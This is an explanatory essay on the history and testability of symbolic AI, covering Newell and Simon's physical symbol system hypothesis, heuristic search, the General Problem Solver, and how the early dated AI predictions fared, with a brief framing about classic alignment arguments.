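# Symbolic AI's Theories of Intelligence, How They Fared, and Whether Classic Alignment Arguments Share Their Weakness

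## Background: symbolic AI, learning methods and what it takes to test a theory of intelligence

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) builds programs from explicit, human-readable symbols, rules for changing them, and search through the possibilities those rules allow. It dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, and people now often call it good old-fashioned AI, or GOFAI. Its leading researchers offered it both as engineering and as a theory that intelligence, in people as much as in machines, consists of manipulating symbols by rule. Many of them expected machines to match human ability within a generation. Today's AI systems mostly learn from data instead of using rules written by people.

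AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Its classic arguments date mainly from the 2000s and early 2010s, before anyone had built a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word). Their writers therefore reasoned from an abstract picture of an ideal agent, one that maximizes a numerical score called a utility function. In both symbolic AI and alignment, researchers made general claims before there were machines that could confirm them, and it is fair to ask what evidence could have shown those claims wrong.

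### One small task, done two ways

Suppose a machine receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether they differ. A programmer using the symbolic approach names the inputs A and B and writes if-then rules: if A is 1 and B is 0, output yes; if A is 0 and B is 1, output yes; otherwise, output no. "A", "1" and "yes" are symbols, marks that stand for something and that the program can store, compare and copy. A rule applies when its condition matches what the program has stored. Anyone can read the rules and see why the machine produced its output.

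A programmer who cannot write down a solution can have the machine search for one. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon, two founders of the field, described a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates. For the small task, the generator could join A and B with the words "and", "or" and "not", and the test could check each expression against the four possible pairs of inputs. "A or B" gives the right answer for three pairs and fails when both inputs are 1. "Not both A and B" also gets three right and fails when both are 0. A program that starts by combining the expressions that came closest will soon reach "A or B, but not both", which passes all four.

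That preference for near-misses is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for trying likely candidates first, and a search that follows one is a heuristic search. Without heuristics, any machine soon has too many possibilities to check. For n inputs, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of assigning yes or no to the possible cases, which comes to 16 for two inputs, 256 for three and more than four billion for five.

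A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and contains no such rules. Each connection has a number, called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the sum. The weights are set by training, an automatic procedure that feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

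In Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who had long studied such networks, described an experiment in which a small network took 2,232 rounds of training to learn this task of telling whether two inputs differ. Papert pointed out that either of the two "yes" cases alone would have been much easier to learn than both together.

The network needed an intermediate layer of units between input and output. Suppose instead that a single unit outputs 1 whenever w₁A + w₂B is greater than some threshold t. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, which means that the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, whatever weights are chosen. With an intermediate layer, one unit can detect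 whether at least one input is 1, another can detect whether both are, and the output unit can subtract the second signal from the first.

A programmer can do in one line what took the learning method over two thousand rounds, but only by already knowing the rule. That is easy for telling two digits apart. Nobody can state the rule for recognizing a face or a spoken word, so learning has an advantage there that the toy example doesn't show. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a comparison of old and new AI in Communications of the ACM, contrasts knowledge that people code explicitly with knowledge dispersed over connection weights. The drawback of learning is that nobody can read this second kind of knowledge by looking at the weights.

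### From Dartmouth to language models

Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work for two months at Dartmouth College in 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They already knew that trying all possible answers in order was very inefficient. They also listed "neuron nets" as a topic, along with language and abstraction, so AI was not purely symbolic even at the start.

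For some years, researchers pursued symbolic AI and neural networks side by side. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems by searching a tree of possible steps and pruning the unpromising branches, according to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a neural network built in hardware in the late 1950s, took input from a 400-pixel camera and passed it through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms* in the same magazine. Symbolic AI then became dominant. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved how little a network with a single layer of weights could do, and in the 1970s and 1980s researchers cited work on neural networks far less often than symbolic work.

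The best-known AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s were all symbolic. The General Problem Solver was designed to separate problem-solving methods from any particular subject. The robot Shakey planned routes through rooms, and SHRDLU answered typed English questions about a simulated table of blocks. Funders grew impatient with some of this work, but *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the research community kept growing through the 1970s, contrary to the usual account.

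The 1980s brought a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules taken from human experts. By then, Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* notes, the major textbooks covered only symbolic methods. In one of them, published in 1983, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, on the grounds that none had succeeded. The boom collapsed at the end of the decade. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

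Learning methods came back mostly under other names, such as pattern recognition and machine learning. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how a procedure called backpropagation could adjust the weights in a network with intermediate layers. Difficulty doing this had held such networks back. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on language processing. Learning methods drew much wider attention in 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Hinton and two students, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin over programs that specialists had refined for years.

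In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that makes it practical to train on enormous collections of text. The large language models built on it reached the general public with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers now also build language-model agents by giving these models tools and having them carry out tasks over many steps.

### Why a failed program does not refute the theory

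It would be easy to read this chronology as a verdict: symbolic programs lost, so the symbolic theory of intelligence was false. The inference is too quick, for a reason that the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem worked out early in the twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, Duhem saw that a hypothesis taken alone predicts nothing. Scientists derive a prediction from the hypothesis plus auxiliary assumptions, about their instruments, about background conditions, about everything else that could affect the result. In outline:

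theory T + auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ → prediction P

If P turns out false, then at least one item on the left is false. Logic does not tell anyone which.

Two cases from astronomy show how this can go well or badly. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, so astronomers tried the same remedy and proposed a planet called Vulcan, close to the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. Blaming the auxiliary assumption was reasonable both times, because astronomers could test for a missing planet by pointing a telescope at its predicted position.

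A symbolic theory of intelligence also needs auxiliary assumptions before it predicts anything about a particular program. These are that the machine has enough memory and speed, that the program has enough rules and the right ones, and that the heuristics suit the task. Newell and Simon included one of these assumptions in their physical symbol system hypothesis, the claim that a machine which stores and transforms symbol structures has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They claimed general intelligence only for a system "of sufficient size".

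Researchers disagreed over the years about what AI was short of. In 1955 McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was the programs, not the capacity of the machines. Twenty years later Newell and Simon attributed the pace of progress to modest research funds and the labour of building each large system. In 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA began a large programme on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for wide use once hardware improved. Any of these diagnoses could have been right. But a claim that a method will work given "enough" of something can't be checked unless it specifies an amount, because its supporters can always ask for more.

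A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a program succeeds if the theory is true and the auxiliary assumptions hold, and fails otherwise. Let a be the probability that the assumptions hold. If the theory is false, the program is certain to fail; if the theory is true, it still fails with probability 1 − a. By Bayes' rule, a failure then multiplies the odds against the theory by 1/(1 − a). Someone who was 95 per cent sure of the assumptions should multiply those odds by 20, while someone who gave them a 10 per cent chance should multiply them by only about 1.1.

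Ten failures of the second sort combine to give a factor of nearly 3, but only if the assumptions fail independently. If the same lack of memory caused all ten programs to fail, the other nine failures add no evidence to the first.

Successes are ambiguous as well. A program that plays decent chess fits the theory that manipulating symbols produces intelligence in general, but it fits equally well the theory that the program's methods just happen to suit chess. People also disagree about what counts as partial success. Papert observed that a short flight is still a flight, whereas a little intelligence looks like stupidity, so it is hard to tell whether a weak program is a first step or a dead end.

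Two different descriptions of early AI research both fitted the programs it produced. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticizing the field in the 1960s, saw a recurrent pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in work on translation, games and pattern recognition (quoted in Chauvet 2018, *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*). In 1975, Newell and Simon looked back on two decades of the same field and saw slow but continuous progress, with no limit yet in sight.

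A decisive test would have helped, meaning an observation that a theory's holders and critics agree beforehand would count heavily for or against it. This is a weaker requirement than the "crucial experiment" of older philosophy of science, a single result that proves one theory and refutes its rival. Duhem denied that crucial experiments exist, using the example of Foucault's finding that light travels faster in air than in water. The theory that light consists of particles implied the reverse. Duhem argued that the result showed only that the assumptions of Newton's optics could not all be true, and that physicists could have built another particle theory to fit it. A decisive test rules out such a rescue in practice, though not in logic, because both sides have accepted the auxiliary assumptions before seeing the result and would look foolish disowning them afterwards.

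AI has had something close to this for narrow questions. Entrants in the ImageNet contest worked on the same task and were scored the same way, so AlexNet's win was hard to dismiss. But it was evidence about the best way to recognize images, and someone could fully accept it and still think that reasoning works by manipulating symbols.

Calling a theory "untested" can therefore mean either that nobody has done any experiments or that people have done many, none of which could settle the general claim. Only the second charge could plausibly be made against symbolic AI. By 1975 Newell and Simon could point to "scores, if not hundreds" of working programs, and they regarded every one as an experiment. They were right that such experiments teach a good deal. Their example was a theorem prover that fails to control the explosion of possibilities in its search. A look inside after a few runs, they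 wrote, "reveals the flaw and lets us proceed to the next attempt". Researchers who work this way attribute the flaw to the program and start the next attempt from the same theory.

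## The physical symbol system hypothesis and the evidence offered for it

In their Turing Award lecture of October 1975, published the following March, Newell and Simon gave the standard formulation of the theory that researchers kept returning to after each failed program. Many in the field held looser versions, but Newell and Simon's is the easiest to examine because they defined their terms, stated a claim and said what evidence they had.

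Newell and Simon called the claim a "law of qualitative structure", meaning a short general statement about what kind of thing a science studies. Biology has the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, geology has plate tectonics, and medicine has the germ theory of disease. None of these makes many quantitative predictions by itself. Germ theory was valuable because it gave doctors something to look for, and Newell and Simon wanted their hypothesis to do the same for people who study intelligence.

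### Symbols, designation and interpretation

Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as part of a larger structure, which they called an expression. In a computer, the pattern might be an arrangement of charges in memory, and an expression might be several such patterns side by side. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. The word "physical" means that engineers can build such a machine and that its symbols need not be ones that people use.

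So far the symbols don't mean anything. Newell and Simon gave them meaning with two definitions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Suppose a robot's memory contains (ON CUP TABLE). If this expression enables the robot to find the cup and pick it up, then CUP designates the cup.

A system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. The robot might also hold the expression (GRASP CUP), which it can copy or edit like any other expression but can also execute. A machine that can do both can put together a plan, inspect it and change it before acting on it.

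Newell and Simon added five requirements, which they had time only to list:

1. A symbol can designate any expression whatever. Nothing about the symbol fixes in advance what it stands for.
2. For every process the machine can carry out, some expression designates that process.
3. The machine has processes for creating any expression and for modifying any expression in any way.
4. Expressions are stable, and last until the machine changes or deletes them.
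5. The number of expressions the machine can hold is essentially unlimited.

Newell and Simon pointed out that this comes close to describing an ordinary general-purpose computer, and closer still to describing one running LISP, the symbol-handling language that McCarthy created in 1959 and 1960. The requirements still exclude many systems, such as a thermostat, which responds to temperature but can't construct a new expression about it.

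The idea of designation grew out of programming practice. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, were working with lists whose entries were the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, but none did, because each symbol led only to further symbols.

### The two hypotheses

Newell and Simon's central claim is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, "upon analysis", to be such a system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to exhibit general intelligence. "General intelligent action" meant action with the same scope as human action, so that in any real situation the system can behave in a way that serves its own ends and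 adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

The sufficiency and necessity claims need different evidence. The sufficiency claim is that a physical symbol system can be organized to be generally intelligent. A single generally intelligent symbol system would establish it, but no number of failed programs could refute it, because a different way of organizing the system might still work. The necessity claim covers every possible intelligent system, so favourable cases can't establish it, but one clear exception would refute it. In 1975 nobody had built a generally intelligent symbol system or found an intelligent system that clearly wasn't a symbol system.

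A simple argument for sufficiency starts from the fact that a physical symbol system is a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation that someone can fully specify. Newell later demonstrated this for a small example system in his 1980 paper *Physical Symbol Systems*, as UCSD's *Reading guide* to that paper explains. If thinking is computation of any sort, a symbol system could therefore think in principle. But Newell and Simon wanted more than this argument provides. The system might think by simulating a brain neuron by neuron, and then we would learn nothing from its success about whether the brain works with symbols.

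Newell and Simon explicitly made a claim about architecture, meaning how an intelligent machine works. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, accordingly separates two arguments that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, one from their universality and one from the practical success of symbolic programs. He considers universality alone much the weaker argument.

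A second law, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems solve problems by searching. They represent solutions as symbol structures, "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures" until one solves the problem. They have to search because their resources are limited. Any chess program can recognize checkmate, but no one knows a procedure that directly produces a winning strategy, so programs generate possible moves and estimate how good each one is. Newell and Simon said that intelligence, for a machine with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

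### How the General Problem Solver chose its next step

The General Problem Solver (about 1957) made this choice by means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked for an operator (a permitted change) that would reduce it. If the operator couldn't be used yet, the program set a subgoal of making it usable and applied the same procedure to that subgoal.

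The lecture gives a simple algebra example, and adding a bracket to it makes the subgoals easier to see. The equation becomes 5X + 3 = 2(X + 9), and the goal is to reach the form "X = some number". Suppose the programmer has ranked an X on the right as the most important difference from that form, followed by a constant term on the left and then a multiplier attached to X.

1. The program compares the equation with the goal and finds an X on the right. The operator for this difference is to subtract the X term from both sides.
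2. That operator needs a separate X term, and this X is inside a bracket. The program sets up the subgoal of getting a separate X term, and finds that the bracket is the obstacle. It multiplies the bracket out, which gives 5X + 3 = 2X + 18.
3. With the subgoal achieved, it returns to the operator it had put aside and subtracts 2X, which gives 3X + 3 = 18.
4. The most important remaining difference is the 3 on the left. It subtracts 3, which gives 3X = 15.
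5. Only the multiplier remains. It divides by 3, gets X = 5, finds no further differences and stops.

Every step the program takes leads toward the answer. A cruder program could substitute 0, 1, 2 and so on into the original equation. It would find the answer on its sixth attempt, but it would run for ever if the answer were a fraction.

The basic loop is not specific to algebra, so with other differences and operators it can work on a logic problem or a puzzle, which is what the word "General" referred to. But the programmer has to supply the differences, their ranking and the operators, and the solution in the example above depends heavily on the ranking. Newell and Simon acknowledged that researchers were still investigating how a system could produce these itself for a new problem.

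Newell and Simon also used the word "search" very broadly. They counted as search both the algebra solution, which follows a single path without branching, and the work of a chess program that examines a million branches. They discussed a puzzle in which someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take practically for ever. But the missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. Insight seems to replace search here, but Newell and Simon suggested that the search had perhaps only moved to a space of possible ways of representing the problem.

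If any process that generates possibilities and evaluates them counts as search, it is hard to describe a way of solving problems that would be evidence against the heuristic search hypothesis. Newell and Simon also made a narrower claim that was easier to prove wrong. They listed among the important findings of chess research that brute-force search was an unpromising route to good play. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. This was evidence against their claim about brute force but not against the hypothesis, since Deep Blue also generated possibilities and evaluated them.

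### Working programs as evidence of sufficiency

The first kind of evidence was programs that did something intelligent, beginning with the Logic Theorist. Newell, Simon and Shaw took their test problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from the book's five axioms and three rules of inference. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. Simon wrote to Russell about a proof that was shorter and more elegant than the original, and Russell was delighted, according to a history excerpted by Taylor & Francis.

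This was good evidence that symbols and search are enough for elementary logic, but much weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because Whitehead and Russell had already done a large part of the work by choosing the symbols, the permitted steps and the statements worth proving.

Newell and Simon therefore relied on the range of programs as evidence. AI researchers picked a task that calls for intelligence and then wrote a program for it, much as early germ theory researchers had identified a disease and then looked for the germ. Early chess programs counted as successes if they played legally and showed some sign of purpose. A little later they played as well as human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they were competing with serious amateurs. Other researchers had moved on to language, visual scenes, speech and design.

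How far these cases generalize depends on how researchers chose them. Newell and Simon said in one passage that researchers took up the easy and well-structured tasks first, but in another they described the early tasks as "almost randomly selected". Results on easy tasks are much weaker evidence about untried tasks than results on a random sample would have been.

Newell and Simon named only two programs as well-known examples of expert performance: Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. In chess, some kinds of theorem proving and many puzzles, programs played at the level of a competent amateur. Programs that had to see, understand speech or move about in the real world were nowhere near human level. Newell and Simon admitted that they had no deep explanation for this pattern, and that opinions about heuristic search depended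 on the standard set for success. The programs had, however, done best where people had already put the problem into symbols.

The hypothesis also requires a single system that can handle every task, including ones its designers never thought of. Even a hundred programs that each handle one task don't show that such a system is possible. Newell and Simon saw the difficulty, and remarked that it would be "surprising and unappealing" if the programs had nothing in common except being symbol systems. They cited the General Problem Solver, its successors PLANNER and CONNIVER, and a growing stock of shared components as progress towards generality. This was a sensible research plan in 1975, but it was no substitute for a general system, which did not yet exist.

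### People thinking aloud as evidence of necessity

The evidence offered for necessity came from human beings, the one kind of system everyone already accepted as intelligent. If people think by manipulating symbols, it should be possible to write symbolic programs that think as people do. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) says that such a program should do more than get the right answers. It should predict how well a person does on a given task, identify the processes the person uses and the mechanisms that carry them out, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving.

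To study the processes, the researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems and recorded what they said. They used this record, called a protocol, to work out each person's goals and the steps they considered. They then wrote a program intended to go through the same steps and compared its steps with the protocol. Newell and Simon reported that by 1975 models of this kind dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory.

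The method was an advance on theories that never specified a mechanism, but it has several weaknesses as evidence that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. Newell and Simon said that many of the General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms came from careful analysis of protocols. If the program then matches those protocols, it does so partly because it was built from them. Only protocols from new people solving new kinds of problems can test the program.

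Thinking aloud also favours thinking that people can put into words, which is the kind most likely to look like symbol manipulation. This matters in the lecture's chess example, where grandmasters rarely consider more than a hundred branches when choosing a move, while programs of the time considered up to a million. The masters seemed to rely on recognizing familiar patterns, about 50,000 of them. Recognition is fast and hard to describe. Newell and Simon proposed storing the patterns in a symbol system as additional knowledge. Human memory might work that way, but a transcript of what a player says can't show whether it does.

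Some other mechanism might also fit the same behaviour equally well. This worry was hypothetical in 1975 but has since become practical. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a review of three abilities that psychologists had treated as signs of symbols in the mind. People recombine familiar elements freely, so anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". They produce and understand sentences they have never met before. They also learn from few examples. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that traditional neural networks lacked the first ability and so could not be models of the mind.

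Griffiths and colleagues find all three abilities in current networks, to roughly the degree that people have them. Even with GPT-2, an early language model, about 67 per cent of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Some of the most informative results come from networks trained by meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks and so learns new ones quickly. On tasks where people must work out and combine rules, these networks capture the variety of human responses, including departures from the rules, better than purely symbolic models do.

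Some facts in the same review support the case for symbols. The networks learned from material that symbolic systems such as language had generated. Large language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million, and small changes of wording can still cause the models to make errors. Human brains may therefore still use symbols, but we can no longer infer that they must on the grounds that nothing else could produce the same behavior.

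Even if all these doubts were groundless and every human thought were symbol manipulation, that would be evidence about only one species. The hypothesis is that *any* generally intelligent system must be a symbol system, and one example can't show that.

### The absence of a rival

The third kind of evidence was the absence of a specific competing account of how intelligence works. Newell and Simon considered behaviourism, which explains what people do by learned links between stimulus and response, and Gestalt psychology, which emphasizes how the mind organizes experience into wholes. They rejected both as competitors because neither school had demonstrated, or shown how to demonstrate, that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and neither had described those mechanisms nearly as precisely as a program would.

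These were reasonable complaints. But Newell and Simon added that both theories were vague enough to be restated in terms of information processing and so absorbed into their own. That weakens the evidence, because the lack of competitors then partly results from how broadly supporters apply the theory.

The passage on rivals also leaves out neural networks, although Rosenblatt had built one in hardware more than fifteen years earlier. Newell did mention them in a passage from his 1980 paper that Rosenbloom quotes. He judged that the advances of symbolic AI "far outstrip what has been accomplished by other attempts", and he named neural nets, robots driven directly by circuits, and analogue pattern recognition. Unlike in the lecture, Newell here acknowledges that rivals exist and argues that symbolic AI is ahead of them.

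That was a fair summary of how the two approaches compared in 1980, but they had been judged on different tasks. Chauvet recounts that networks at the time needed enormous amounts of calculation for even simple pattern recognition, while symbolic programs handled theorems and logic puzzles with relative ease. Yet Newell and Simon had themselves reported that symbolic programs were far below human level at recognizing scenes and speech. Both approaches looked bad on perception, and the symbolic one looked better overall because it also had results on tasks that were already expressed in symbols.

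The argument that the hypothesis has no good rival holds only until one appears. A rival can be judged by Newell and Simon's two complaints against the psychologists, and neither applies to today's trained neural networks. A network is a program, so its description is as precise as any program's, and it performs complex tasks. Reasoning of the kind found in *Principia* was the symbolic approach's strength, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even GPT-3, a 2020 model that represents information as vectors (lists of numbers), could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. Rosenbloom concludes that neural networks have weakened the case for both halves of the hypothesis. They do better on many problems, so the record of purely symbolic programs is no longer compelling evidence of sufficiency, and they may be a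 working alternative, which weakens the claim of necessity.

### What would have counted as a refutation

Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalization, not a truth of logic, which critics who describe early AI as dogma tend to leave out. They said they knew of no way to prove it and wrote that it "could indeed be false". They noted that some people already thought it was false, and replied that only evidence about the natural world could settle the matter.

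Newell and Simon did not name a result that would have made them give up the hypothesis. Their lecture contains no task at which failure would count against it, and no date or size of machine by which general intelligence should have appeared. Port collected passages from Newell's 1980 paper in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, for a cognitive science course at Indiana University, and these contain no such result either. In them Newell calls the idea "the decisive scientific hypothesis" that had emerged from a quarter of a century of work, and compares its role to that of evolution in biology. Port saw in these passages a strong commitment to an a priori essence, one assumed before observation, and called Newell's notion of information processing "almost spiritual".

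The definitions still imply that a system with general intelligence would refute the hypothesis if it failed one of the requirements, for instance because it had no stable expressions or could not modify them at will. Two problems keep this from being a decisive test.

The first is the comparison with germ theory. Newell and Simon observed that many diseases have causes other than germs, and that these exceptions do not make the theory less important, because doctors can still use it to decide what to look for, even if they do not always find it. If the symbol hypothesis is a law of the same type, finding an intelligent system without symbols would not necessarily refute it. But they defined "necessary" to cover *any* system that exhibits general intelligence, which allows no exceptions. They did not say whether, if an exception appeared, they would keep this strict definition or treat their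 hypothesis as leniently as the laws they admired.

The second obstacle is the phrase "upon analysis". A neural network today usually runs on a digital computer, which is a physical symbol system, or as near to one as a real machine with finite memory can be. The network keeps what it has learned in millions or billions of weights, with no separate expression for each fact. Someone analysing the two will find symbols in the computer but may well not find them in the network. Newell and Simon gave no rule for deciding which of the two is the intelligent system. Almost half a century later, Rosenbloom thought the available evidence could not settle whether neural networks have or need traditional symbols.

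## The dated predictions of 1955 to 1970 and what became of each

Newell and Simon's lecture set no date by which a symbol system ought to be generally intelligent. Elsewhere, though, they and other founders of the field did name dates, some for particular achievements and some for machines that could do anything people do. Critics often cite these forecasts as proof that symbolic AI failed. The best-known ones are these:

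| Forecast | Wording | Due | What happened | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | A "significant advance" on language, abstraction, human problem solving or self-improvement | Summer 1956 | Disappointed McCarthy; fluent use of language came some 65 years later | Learning |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess | "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | Search, with chess knowledge supplied by people |
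| Simon and Newell, 1957: mathematics | "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Arguably 1996, certainly by 2026 | Symbolic search in 1996, learning in 2026 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music | "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Arguably the 1990s | Recombining patterns from existing scores |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | 1967 | True of parts of cognitive psychology only | Not applicable |
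| Simon, 1960, again in 1965 | "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Not met then or since | None so far |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Missed; much closer by 2026 | Learning |
| *Life* magazine, 1970, quoting Minsky | In three to eight years, "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it | None |

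### What the forecasters wrote and what followed

The Dartmouth proposal is the hardest to score because McCarthy and his colleagues didn't define the "significant" advance they expected to make over the summer on at least one item on their list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

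Simon and Newell were much more specific. Simon gave their talk in November 1957 to an audience of operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve business and military decisions. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length. Simon told the audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, conceded that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and made four predictions for the next ten years.

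In 1967 no program was near the chess championship. Deep Blue won its match on 11 May 1997, thirty years late, and Scientific American describes it as the first machine to beat a reigning champion over six games. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, an online post from that year, notes that the official title was not at stake. Deep Blue played mainly by looking ahead through enormous numbers of positions, which it scored with a formula that engineers and chess experts had largely written by hand. The prediction missed its date, but a program of explicit rules and search did eventually beat the champion.

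By then some experts were instead too pessimistic about computer chess. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling an introductory AI class only a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program seemed at first to have produced the predicted theorem. It proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles without drawing any extra lines, and a reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had announced it in about 300 AD. In 1960 Gelernter predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not.

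A better candidate came in 1996, when William McCune's symbolic theorem prover EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. Mathematicians can dispute the importance of that result, but hardly that of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's language model Claude proved in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

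The other two predictions, about music and psychology, have no clear test. In 1957 the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in Palestrina's style of counterpoint, and someone whose judgement Simon trusted found the result aesthetically interesting. By the 1990s David Cope's programs were writing pieces in the styles of famous composers. But the music prediction doesn't specify how many critics must approve. The psychology prediction also allows theories stated as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", which could cover almost any theory that refers to storing and retrieving information. On a strict reading, the psychology prediction was false in 1967 and is still false, although programs did become a normal way of stating theories about memory and problem solving.

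Simon stood by all four predictions. When a colleague wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, he replied that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. The exchange survives as Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998). His assessment seems generous, since none of the four clearly came true within the ten years he had given. It makes more sense if he was judging the direction of progress and ignoring the dates.

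His twenty-year claim is bolder. People usually date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expects people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, face-to-face services and some open-ended problem solving. He means *comparative* advantage, the economic principle that people will end up in the jobs where machines outdo them by least, which applies even when machines can do every job. The context therefore softens his forecast about employment but doesn't weaken his technical claim.

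Minsky was vaguer about time. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong. His description fits the AI of 2026 fairly well, but reaching that point took two generations and a different kind of method.

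The *Life* quotation is the most extreme of the set and the least reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that within three to eight years a machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that a few months after reaching genius level its powers would be incalculable. Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article, which misspells the name of the robot Shakey, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes Shakey as almost ready to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

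The quotation also fits badly with Minsky's forecast from three years earlier, which allowed a generation. But Minsky's later recollection that he had expected AI to take from four to four hundred years has no source earlier than 1981. It seems best to leave the *Life* forecast out of any count of what researchers believed.

### Why informed people were so confident

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) offer a more careful explanation of these predictions than salesmanship. Their five case studies run from the Dartmouth proposal to a 2008 argument about the drives of advanced AI, and they tried to judge each forecast only by what people knew when it was made. By that standard, the Dartmouth proposal looked excellent. Its four signatories were among the people most likely to know what computers could do in 1955. They included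 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer.

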